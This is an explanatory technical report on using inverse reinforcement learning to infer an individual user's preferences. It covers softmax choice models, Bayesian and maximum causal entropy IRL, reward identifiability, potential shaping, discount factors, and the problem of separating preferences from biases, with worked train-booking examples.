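# Inferring an individual user's preferences from interactions and from population data with inverse reinforcement learning

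## How an assistant infers a user's preferences from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they did. It searches for a reward function, a numerical score for each situation and action, that would explain the person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Population IRL, or multi-task IRL, also uses the behaviour of many other people, whose reward functions differ but are correlated. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) points out that reward functions differ even when people perform nominally the same task, because individuals have their own preferences and styles.

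A personal assistant is software that books travel or buys things for someone. It must infer its user's preferences from a short record of that user's choices, perhaps a few dozen bookings, and a much longer record of other people's choices. It must also act in situations that neither record covers, such as a new route or a fare that nobody has paid.

### Why copying past choices is not enough

Suppose a traveller often chooses between two trains for the same journey. Train A costs £40 and takes 2 hours, while train B costs £25 and takes 3 hours. The traveller has mostly taken B, so an assistant that copies past behaviour would buy a ticket for B on this journey.

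Now the traveller needs to go somewhere else, and the options are train C (£60, 1 hour) and train D (£30, 5 hours). D resembles B in being the cheap, slow train. But B cost one extra hour and saved £15, while D costs four extra hours and saves £30. To choose well the assistant needs the rate at which this traveller trades time for money. A simple way to write that down is a utility (the economists' word for reward) of

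$$U = -\,w \times \frac{\text{price}}{10} - \text{hours},$$

where $w$ is the number of extra hours the traveller would accept to save £10. The advantage of B over A is then $1.5w - 1$, and the advantage of D over C is $3w - 4$. A traveller with $w = 1$, who values an hour at £10, prefers B to A and C to D. A traveller with $w = 2$, who values an hour at £5, also prefers B to A, but prefers D to C. The two behave alike on the familiar journey and want different things on the new one.

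Imitation learning methods fit behaviour directly, without inferring a reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues that compared imitation learning with reward inference on a simulated four-legged robot. After the experimenters disabled two legs, a controller trained to imitate a demonstration failed completely, but the robot could learn a new, crawling gait from an inferred reward function. The theory behind this result applies only when each action has only one possible outcome and the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust note that economic choices rarely meet these conditions.

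Economists make a similar argument about policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone gives almost no basis for predicting the effect of a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate behaviour under other tax rates. The accuracy of these simulations depends on how accurate the estimated preferences are.

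The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. They reported that it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This is good evidence that IRL works at scale, but much weaker evidence that it can recover one person's wishes from a few dozen choices, because the function was fitted to the trips of many travellers.

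Inferring a reward also does not guarantee good predictions. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward that reproduces current trips may still give poor predictions for a new toll or a road closure. Similarly, an assistant can use its estimate of $w$ to make a prediction for trains C and D, but that prediction can be wrong.

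### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, which are the situations a person can be in, and a set of actions. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each action in each state. Future rewards count less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so a state has to include anything from the past that still matters.

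A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ of states and the actions taken in them. The total that a person is trying to make large is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

In reinforcement learning, $r$ is known and the task is to find a good $\pi$. In IRL, the assistant must infer $r$ from trajectories and, in the basic version, known transition probabilities. The choice between trains A and B is about the smallest MDP possible, with one state and two actions, either of which ends the process.

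### The softmax choice model

To infer rewards from behaviour, an assistant must assume something about how rewards produce behaviour. The simplest assumption is that people always take the best action. This works badly in the train example because every traveller with $w$ above 2/3 would buy B every time. A purchase of B could therefore never help to distinguish $w = 1$ from $w = 2$, and one purchase of A would rule out both.

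The softmax choice model is more forgiving. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but no action is certain:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{\beta\, Q(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{\beta\, Q(s,a')\}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including its effect on later rewards. The rationality parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Since every action keeps some probability, no record of behaviour is impossible under the model. Gleave and Toyer (2022) consider this important for modelling humans, who often act suboptimally in complex tasks (*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

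With $\beta = 1$, the probability that the traveller buys B is

$$P(\text{B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.5w - 1)}},$$

which is 0.62 at $w = 1$ and 0.88 at $w = 2$. The value $\beta = 1$ is an assumption. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities as they were, and for this reason van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, fix the equivalent parameter at 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

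When one choice affects the next, $Q$ has to include the future. Two equations, the soft Bellman equations, define it:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a} \exp\{\beta\, Q(s,a)\}.$$

The left-hand equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The right-hand equation computes the value of a state from the values of the actions available there. In the ordinary Bellman equation, $V(s)$ is the value of the best action. The soft value is higher when there is more than one action, and approaches the ordinary value as $\beta$ grows. To solve the equations, one starts from any guess for $V$ and applies them repeatedly. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and there are finitely many states, the values converge to a single solution.

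In a two-step version of the example, the traveller first chooses between a station served by both trains and another served only by B. The stations are equally far away, and there is no discounting. At $w = 1$, train A is worth −6 and train B −5.5. The station with both trains is worth $\log(e^{-6} + e^{-5.5}) = -5.03$, more than the −5.5 of the station with only B, so the traveller goes there with probability 0.62. At $w = 2$, train A is less attractive, so having it as an option adds less to the station's value, and the probability falls to 0.53.

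The probability of a whole trajectory under a candidate reward function is a product over its steps:

$$P(\tau \mid r) = P(s_0) \prod_t \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\pi_r$ is the softmax policy for $r$. The starting probability and the transition probabilities are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel when the assistant compares two of them. Only the probabilities of the person's actions matter. For a traveller who goes to the station with both trains and then buys B, the product is 0.38 at $w = 1$ and 0.47 at $w = 2$.

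### Bayesian IRL

Given this likelihood, the most direct method is Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the record of behaviour and $P(r)$ the prior, the posterior is

$$P(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{D} \mid r)\, P(r).$$

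Take an assistant that starts with even odds between $w = 1$ and $w = 2$, and sees the traveller buy B once. The posterior probability of $w = 2$ is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.62} = 0.59.$$

This is a small shift, because both kinds of traveller usually buy B. A purchase of A is more informative. Its probability is 0.38 at $w = 1$ and 0.12 at $w = 2$, so one purchase lowers the probability of $w = 2$ from 0.50 to 0.24. Five purchases of B in a row raise it from 0.50 to 0.85, while three are not quite enough to offset a single purchase of A. In the two-station version, a traveller who goes to the station with both trains and then buys B raises the probability of $w = 2$ only to 0.55, because keeping the fast train available is slight evidence for $w = 1$.

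If the assistant maximises the traveller's expected utility, it can choose between trains C and D by putting the average of $w$ into $3w - 4$. With even odds the average is 1.5, and D is better by 0.5. After one purchase of A the average falls to 1.24, and C is better by 0.28. That purchase has changed which train the assistant should book on a different journey, which copying could not have done.

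Nobody can list all the candidate rewards for realistic problems, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from the posterior instead. As Rawat and Rust explain, this method uses the same softmax rule as the equations above and differs only in computing $Q$ from the ordinary Bellman equation, as though every later choice would be the best one. The two ways of computing $Q$ agree when the user makes a single choice of train.

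A drawback of Bayesian IRL is the computation it requires. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments. Its advantage for a personal assistant is that it shows how uncertain the inferred preferences are, and they are very uncertain when the record of choices is short. The result also depends heavily on the prior, which can incorporate other people's choices.

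### Maximum causal entropy IRL

The other main approach produces one reward function. It begins with features, the measurable properties of an action that might matter to the person, such as price and hours. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, with features $\phi$ and weights $\theta$. The expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of the feature counts, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature. Any policy that matches the demonstrator's feature counts therefore earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are.

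Many policies can have the same feature counts. Maximum causal entropy IRL selects the most random of them, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond what the record requires. The quantity it maximises is

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

subject to matching the demonstrated feature counts. Gleave and Toyer give a formal argument for this choice as well: if an adversary could pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy one would keep the expected log loss lowest.

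"Causal" means that the entropy being maximised covers only the person's choices, not randomness in the environment. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) developed the approach on driving routes and maximised the entropy of whole trajectories. When outcomes are uncertain, that entropy also includes randomness in the environment, such as train delays, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable and possibly risky results. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected this by conditioning each action only on information available at the time.

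The solution to this constrained problem is the softmax policy with the soft Bellman equations, at $\beta = 1$. The multipliers that enforce feature matching are the reward weights $\theta$. These weights also maximise the likelihood of the observed actions, because the gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts that the current weights predict. The algorithm therefore solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, computes the feature counts of the resulting policy, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference from the demonstrated counts, and repeats.

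Suppose the traveller buys B on seven journeys out of ten and pays an average of £29.50 across all ten. With the weight on hours fixed at 1 and the weight on price at $w = 1$, the model predicts an average of £30.66, which is too high, so $w$ has to rise. At $w = 2$ it predicts £26.79, which is too low. The predicted average matches the actual £29.50 at $w = 1.23$.

This procedure fails with very little data. If the record is one purchase of B, the demonstrated average is £25, and the model can match it only by giving B a probability of 1. The estimate of $w$ then grows without limit, whereas the same purchase moved the Bayesian assistant only from 0.50 to 0.59. Methods based on maximum causal entropy have the better record in large problems, including simulated robot control, but an assistant that uses one for a new user needs a prior or an equivalent penalty on extreme weights.

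### Origins in machine learning and economics

Russell (1998) posed inverse reinforcement learning as a problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, so behaviour alone does not identify a single reward function.

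Economists had been working on a closely related question since the 1970s. In 1973, Daniel McFadden derived the softmax formula, which economists call the multinomial logit, for one-off choices. In 1987, John Rust extended it to sequences of choices, in what became the field of dynamic discrete choice. Inverse reinforcement learning had some connection to this work, as Russell's extended abstract cites a 1994 paper by Rust on whether people behave according to Bellman's principle.

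In McFadden and Rust's account, a person takes the option with the highest sum of a value $Q(s,a)$ and a term $\varepsilon(a)$ that the person knows and the observer does not, so the choice looks random only to the observer. If the hidden terms are independent across options and over time and follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel or type I extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities from the observer's side are exactly softmax, with the same soft Bellman equations. Rawat and Rust show that under these assumptions the econometric model and maximum causal entropy IRL are nearly identical. Van der Laan and colleagues treat them as one model and note that at $\gamma = 0$ it reduces to McFadden's model of a one-off choice, as in the example of trains A and B.

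The shared formula allows two explanations of an unusual choice. Much of the IRL literature would say that a traveller with $w = 2$ who buys A has made a random mistake. In the economic explanation, the traveller may have had an early meeting that the assistant didn't know about, which made A the right choice. Rawat and Rust prefer the economic explanation because they see no clear reason why people should care about the randomness of their own behaviour. Both explanations give the purchase a probability of 0.12, so the assistant cannot tell from a record of purchases which one is correct.

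## What one user's choices leave undetermined

More data would improve the assistant's estimates, but some questions about a user's preferences stay open however long the record is. Suppose that the user follows the softmax choice model exactly, and that the assistant knows the rationality parameter $\beta$, the discount factor $\gamma$, the transition probabilities and, after long observation, the user's exact policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the policy can in principle be learned this way. A softmax user keeps trying every action, so the observed frequencies converge on the true probabilities if every state can be reached from every other. The next section covers biased users and users whose rationality parameter is unknown.

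If a user always took a best action, a record of their behaviour would determine almost nothing about their reward function. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. A reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the user does and 0 to everything else also fits any such record.

The softmax choice model rules out most of these explanations, because the probabilities show by how much one action beats another:

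$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

When a choice has no later consequences, $Q$ is the reward. A traveller who buys train B on 62 per cent of journeys has log-odds of 0.5 in its favour, and setting $1.5w-1$ equal to 0.5 gives $w=1$. Unlimited data on a single pair of trains would therefore determine how this traveller trades time for money. But when actions have later consequences, $Q$ also includes future rewards, and the user's choices determine only differences in this total.

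### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch work out exactly which reward functions remain. For a given policy $\pi$ they are the functions

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v$ can assign any number to each state.

Every compatible reward has this form. Under the softmax model, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Writing $Q$ as the reward plus the discounted future value and solving for the reward gives the formula with $v=V$. Conversely, any $v$ defines a reward $r$ through the formula. With $v$ as the future value, $r$ plus the discounted future value is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation for $V$ gives back $v(s)$, because the probabilities at each state add up to 1. Since the soft Bellman equations have only one solution, $v$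 is the value function for $r$. The user's policy is therefore compatible with any assignment of values to states.

Counting gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities at each state must add up to 1. This leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state.

Consider a user who moves between home and an office. At each step the user can stay or switch, all four rewards are 0, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$. The user then chooses each action half the time, and both states have a soft value of 6.93. Now raise $v$ by 10 at the office and leave it alone at home. The formula gives a second set of rewards:

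| Action | Zero reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the office | 0 | −9 |
| Stay at the office | 0 | 1 |
| Go home | 0 | 10 |

The shaped reward describes someone who dreads going to the office and is delighted to leave, yet this person also chooses each action half the time. Going to the office lowers the immediate reward by 9 but leads to a state worth 10 more at the next step. Discounting reduces that 10 to 9, so the loss and the gain cancel.

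This change is called potential shaping, and the added numbers, here 0 and 10, are the potential. If the potential is the same in every state, shaping only adds a constant to every reward, which never affects behaviour. With two states, that leaves one dimension of real ambiguity, the difference between their potentials.

### When the ambiguity changes the best action

Suppose the office closes, and a user who sets off for it ends up back at home. Both actions at home now lead to the same place, so only their immediate rewards matter. Under the zero reward, the user still sets off half the time. Under the shaped reward, setting off has a reward of −9 and no later gain to offset it, so its probability falls to $1/(1+e^{9})$, about 1 in 8,000. An assistant with unlimited data on the old routine has no basis for choosing between these predictions.

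The two would agree if the shaped reward also depended on the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell, who introduced potential shaping in 1999, let rewards do so, and Cao and colleagues note that shaping then preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The −9 would then be the reward for arriving at the office, and a user who never arrives would not receive it. But the old record contains no journey that started and ended at home, so the assistant has no reason to attach the −9 to arriving rather than to setting off.

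Other uses of the inferred reward are safe. Shaping adds $v(s_t)-\gamma v(s_{t+1})$ at each step, and over a whole trajectory these terms collapse:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[v(s_t)-\gamma v(s_{t+1})\big]=v(s_0).$$

Every plan from the same starting state therefore gains the same amount. Under the shaped reward, a user who starts at the office and stays there forever collects 1 at each step, which totals 10 after discounting. A user who goes home and stays there collects 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. Both plans are worth 10 more than under the zero reward. Van der Laan and colleagues conclude that an assistant can use $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ itself as the reward, which amounts to setting $v=0$, and still rank plans correctly. Rawat and Rust call the same function a trivial estimator because it fits any observed policy perfectly. It is the wrong reward in general, but it is good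 enough for comparing plans in the environment and at the discount factor that produced the behaviour.

The assistant can also predict correctly after an option is removed. Suppose the user can reach the office by train or by bus, and all rewards are still 0. Home now has three actions and the office two. The soft value rises with the number of options, so the user favors staying at home, with probability 0.41, and takes the train or the bus with probability 0.30 each. If the bus service ends, an assistant that rescaled the two remaining probabilities would predict 0.58 for staying at home. The correct probability is 0.50, because home and the office now have the same number of options. Every compatible reward, including $\log\pi$, gives 0.50, so the assistant can improve on copying without knowing which reward is true.

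The home-office ambiguity thus matters when an action starts to lead to a different outcome, or when the assistant plans with a different discount factor from the user's, but not when the assistant chooses among existing actions or removes some. Rawat and Rust point to similarly mixed findings in economics by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, where some predictions depend heavily on how the economist resolves the ambiguity and others don't depend on it at all.

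### Observing the user in a second environment

After the closure exposes the ambiguity, the assistant can resolve it by watching what the user does next. If the user still sets off half the time, they don't dislike setting off, so the shaped reward is wrong. If they stop setting off, their reward is the shaped one or something close to it.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Take two environments with the same states and actions and the same reward function, but with different transition probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ or different discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Two softmax policies determine the reward, up to an added constant, if the equations

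$$v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}p_1(s'\mid s,a)\,v_1(s') = v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}p_2(s'\mid s,a)\,v_2(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

have no solution in which both $v_1$ and $v_2$ vary from state to state. A change to the reward can stay hidden only if it is potential shaping in both environments at once, and the condition excludes that. In the home-office example, the closure forces $v_1$ to be equal at home and at the office, which removes the shaped reward.

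This condition is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test on a matrix. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments, $I$ the identity matrix and $|S|$ the number of states. The policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

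$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

The rank is the number of independent columns. The required rank is one less than the total of $2|S|$ columns, and this difference corresponds to the harmless constant. For the open and closed office, the rank is 3, as required.

Environments without special structure tend to meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated random transition probabilities for 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. On a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward from two demonstrators whose moves went astray at different rates, and also from two who differed only in their discount factors.

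Real environments often include an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose next value depends only on its present value and not on anything the user does. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable when the state includes such a variable, however many environments the assistant observes. For example, a user's choices between trains cannot show how much they enjoy sunshine, because no train changes the weather, so the enjoyment adds the same amount to every option. This gap does not matter when the assistant is booking trains, but it does when the assistant is choosing a holiday destination, because the destination affects the weather the user gets.

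The same paper shows when such gaps are harmless. Suppose the assistant has observed the user in some environments and must act in a new one. Every reward that fits the old observations gives an optimal policy in the new environment if and only if watching the user there would not narrow down the reward further. The closed office does not meet this condition. A 400-state grid with a changing wind met it with data from four demonstrators facing different wind patterns. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it led to the correct policy under winds that none of the demonstrators had faced. Similarly, in a model of company investment, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 required for identification, but data from two levels of economic volatility were enough to predict behaviour at a third level, 15 times higher than the larger of the two.

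Even when the rank test is passed, the assistant may learn little from a realistic amount of data. Suppose that instead of closing, the office becomes slightly harder to reach, so that some trips fail and leave the user at home. The user knows the failure rate and adapts to it. A user with the zero reward still sets off half the time. If 10 per cent of trips fail, a user with the shaped reward sets off 37 per cent of the time, and about 60 decisions are enough to separate that from 50 per cent by two standard errors. If 1 per cent fail, the user with the shaped reward sets off 48.8 per cent of the time, and the same comparison takes about 6,500 decisions, even though both cases have full rank.

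Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, found the same relationship in competition between firms, where a firm's profit depends on what its rivals do. In the simplest case, if a rival's behaviour varies a tenth as much, researchers need roughly a hundred times as much data. In records of American airlines entering routes, the best-measured comparison that depended on a rival had an interval 52.7 log-odds units wide, while the observed behaviour spanned only 8.9, even though the rank test had classed that comparison as identified. The same arithmetic applies to individual users, and a personal assistant usually has far less data than an airline economist.

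To learn about the potential, the assistant has to observe the user when the same action leads somewhere different. Two other kinds of experiment would be easy to run but would not help. Hiding options from the user teaches the assistant nothing about the potential, because every compatible reward makes the same prediction about a shorter menu. Paying the user a known sum to go to the office does not help either, because adding the payment to the zero reward and to the shaped reward changes behaviour in the same way. Liu and Lin likewise do not count a subsidy as a second environment if it leaves the transition probabilities unchanged.

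*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper by Amin and Singh, lets the learner design the environments. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, a suitable series of environments determines a reward that depends only on the state, up to an added constant and a change of scale. The scale remains undetermined because the demonstrator always takes a best action, so the learner has no choice probabilities from which to infer how strong a preference is. Researchers can build such a series in a laboratory, but a personal assistant would have to disrupt the user's life to do so, and the user's preferences would have to stay the same throughout.

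### Assumptions that select one reward

With data from only one environment, the assistant has to add an assumption. Econometricians commonly choose a reference action in each state and treat its reward as known. This fixes one number per state, which is exactly how many the policy leaves undetermined. An outside option, such as buying nothing, is a natural reference action, with its reward set to zero.

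Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous", and the home-office example shows how large the resulting errors can be. Suppose the shaped reward is the true one, and the assistant assumes that staying put earns 0 in both places. This is correct at home but off by 1 at the office. The only compatible reward is then zero everywhere, so the assistant misjudges going to the office by 9 and going home by 10. A mistake about the reference action persists at every future step, which multiplies it by $1/(1-\gamma)=10$ at a discount factor of 0.9. The model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the record.

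Van der Laan and colleagues show that fixing an average reward in each state works as well as fixing the reward of one action. The average can come from separate data with directly measured rewards. An assistant could collect such data by asking the user to rate a few actions, provided the ratings are on the same scale as the rewards.

The assistant could instead assume that the user cares only about which state they are in. In the home-office example, staying at home and setting off would then be equally rewarding, as would the two actions at the office. The shaped reward violates both conditions, so only the zero reward remains, up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues note that this assumption works in one environment under the same rank condition as using two discount factors. The assumption is plausible for a robot that has to reach a target, but doubtful for a commuter, who may like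 the office and hate the journey.

Limiting the reward to a set of features is often a more believable restriction. The assistant could predict a choice between trains C and D only because it assumed that price and hours were all that mattered. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward in the investment model to a weighted combination of output, existing capital and new investment, the same two environments determined all three weights exactly. But the assistant can misread a user who cares about something that is not on the list. If a traveller pays more for a quiet carriage, an assistant that knows only prices and hours would infer that the traveller places a high value on time.

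A deadline can also help. If the user's routine ends on a known date and the assistant knows what the final state is worth, the probabilities of the last decision show the immediate rewards directly, because no unknown future affects it. For example, if nothing after the final step has any value, a user with the zero reward still sets off for the office half the time on the last day, while one with the shaped reward almost never does. Cao and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions, including a reward that does not change over time, behaviour up to a deadline determines the reward up to a constant. The assistant needs to see many such endings, though, because each one supplies only one last decision.

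### Misjudging the discount factor

All these results assume that the assistant knows how much the user discounts the future. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because choices do not determine it without further assumptions or information. For a single policy, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a compatible reward at every discount factor, so a good fit is not evidence that the assistant has chosen the right discount factor.

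Observing the user's choices under two discount factors can resolve the home-office ambiguity if the assistant knows both factors. Suppose the user's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, perhaps because the user expects to move soon. With the zero reward, the user still goes to the office 50 per cent of the time. With the shaped reward, going to the office still reduces reward by 9, but the extra 10 at the next step is now worth only 5. The log-odds of going are therefore −4, and the user goes 1.8 per cent of the time.

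Suppose the assistant observes both policies but mistakenly believes that the second discount factor is 0.7. To produce log-odds of −4 at 0.7, the potential at the office has to be 20 instead of 10. The assistant therefore infers rewards of 0, −18, 2 and 20, double the true ones. Under its mistaken belief, these rewards fit both policies perfectly and are the only ones that do, up to a constant, so the identification theorem yields a unique but wrong answer.

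Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied this problem for several demonstrators who share a reward function but discount the future differently. They proved that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, there may be no reward function that reproduces all the policies, or there may be a unique one that differs from the true one. The first outcome is better for an assistant, because it can then tell that an assumption is wrong.

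In experiments on a small test problem with two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors on a fine grid had a unique reward that fitted the behaviour perfectly. About 40 per cent of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks. With three demonstrators, in this problem and two others, only the true discount factors allowed any reward to fit. Each extra demonstrator adds more equations than unknowns, so usually no reward fits the behaviour under the wrong discount factors.

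The home-office example is an exception. If the assistant also has to guess the third discount factor, it can keep the doubled rewards and still fit the new policy. For instance, a third policy from a user with a discount factor of 0 would have log-odds of −9, which the doubled rewards reproduce with a discount factor of 0.45. Yao and colleagues also worked with exact policies, whereas with a few dozen noisy choices, several sets of discount factors could fit about equally well. One user also rarely supplies three different discount factors.

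## Telling preferences apart from mistakes and false beliefs

This report has so far assumed that the assistant knows how its user turns preferences into choices, but real assistants do not know this. A user may choose carelessly, underestimate delays or be unaware of a better option. The assistant then has to use the same record of behaviour to infer both the reward function and the planner, the possibly biased process that turns the reward function into behaviour.

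### Strong preferences and consistent choices

The mildest version of the problem arises when the softmax choice model is correct but the assistant does not know the rationality parameter $\beta$. If the traveller buys train B on 62 per cent of journeys, the assistant then knows only that

$$\beta\,(1.5w-1)=0.5.$$

This holds for a fairly consistent traveller with $w=1$ and $\beta=1$ and for a careless one with $w=2$ and $\beta=0.25$. A second kind of journey, with a choice between trains C and D, distinguishes them because the consistent traveller takes D 27 per cent of the time and the careless one takes it 62 per cent of the time.

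We cannot infer the overall scale of the rewards from any set of journeys, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. A person who cares a great deal but chooses inconsistently therefore has the same choice probabilities as someone who cares half as much and chooses twice as consistently.

This is harmless when the assistant books for one person, because the ranking of the options does not change, but it matters when the assistant weighs one person's preferences against another's. Suppose two people must travel together, and with $\beta=1$ for both, the first prefers C by 1 and the second prefers D by 2. The total favours D. If the second traveller's $\beta$ is really 4, the same choices imply a preference of only 0.5 for D, and C is the better booking for the pair. The scale also matters when a person's consistency varies, because an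 assistant that assumes a constant $\beta$ will misread careless late-night purchases as weaker preferences.

Multiplying by a negative number works just as well. A user with $\beta=-1$ tends to pick the worse options, so if the signs of all their rewards are also reversed, they behave exactly like a user with $\beta=1$ and the original rewards. The record can't distinguish these two users, so the assistant assumes that $\beta$ is positive.

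### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how far this problem extends. They model a person as a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$, where the planner can be any function from reward functions to policies. They assume the assistant knows the environment and the person's exact policy $\pi$, so it can learn nothing more by watching. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the person if $p(R)=\pi$.

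Every reward function $R$ then belongs to some compatible pair, because the planner can be one that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$. Behaviour therefore places no restriction on $R$. Observing the person in more environments resolved the ambiguity of potential shaping, but it does not help here, because the planner can ignore the reward function in all of them.

For a traveller who always buys train B, the compatible pairs include these:

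| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | The traveller's real trade-off between time and money | Book the train that suits the traveller |
| Picks the worst option | The real trade-off with its sign reversed | Book the train that suits the traveller least |
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | Book anything |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the traveller does | Copy the traveller |
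| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the traveller does | Do anything except what the traveller would do |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue against choosing the simplest compatible pair, although simplicity is the usual way to choose among hypotheses that fit equally well. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes very little code, so the second pair is about as simple as the first.

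The sensible pair can be at most slightly simpler than the degenerate ones, even though a sensible reward function can summarise thousands of choices in a few numbers. A program for the policy can use the same compression internally, and the degenerate pairs built from that policy inherit it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex. It has to specify how large each bias is, which the policy alone does not. For example, in an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as a mistake also vary, between American and Indian respondents in one study and within the same person in another. These arguments are qualitative, and the conjecture is the least secure step. The main conclusion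 doesn't depend on it, because simplicity also couldn't pick out the right pair if the pairs were equally complex.

A more technical weakness is that program length depends on the programming language. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. A language in which "maximise" is ten bits shorter than "minimise" would make the sensible pair far more probable than its reversal. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their result to languages that express the basic operations briefly. A user's behaviour cannot show which language is right, so picking one for this purpose adds an assumption about people.

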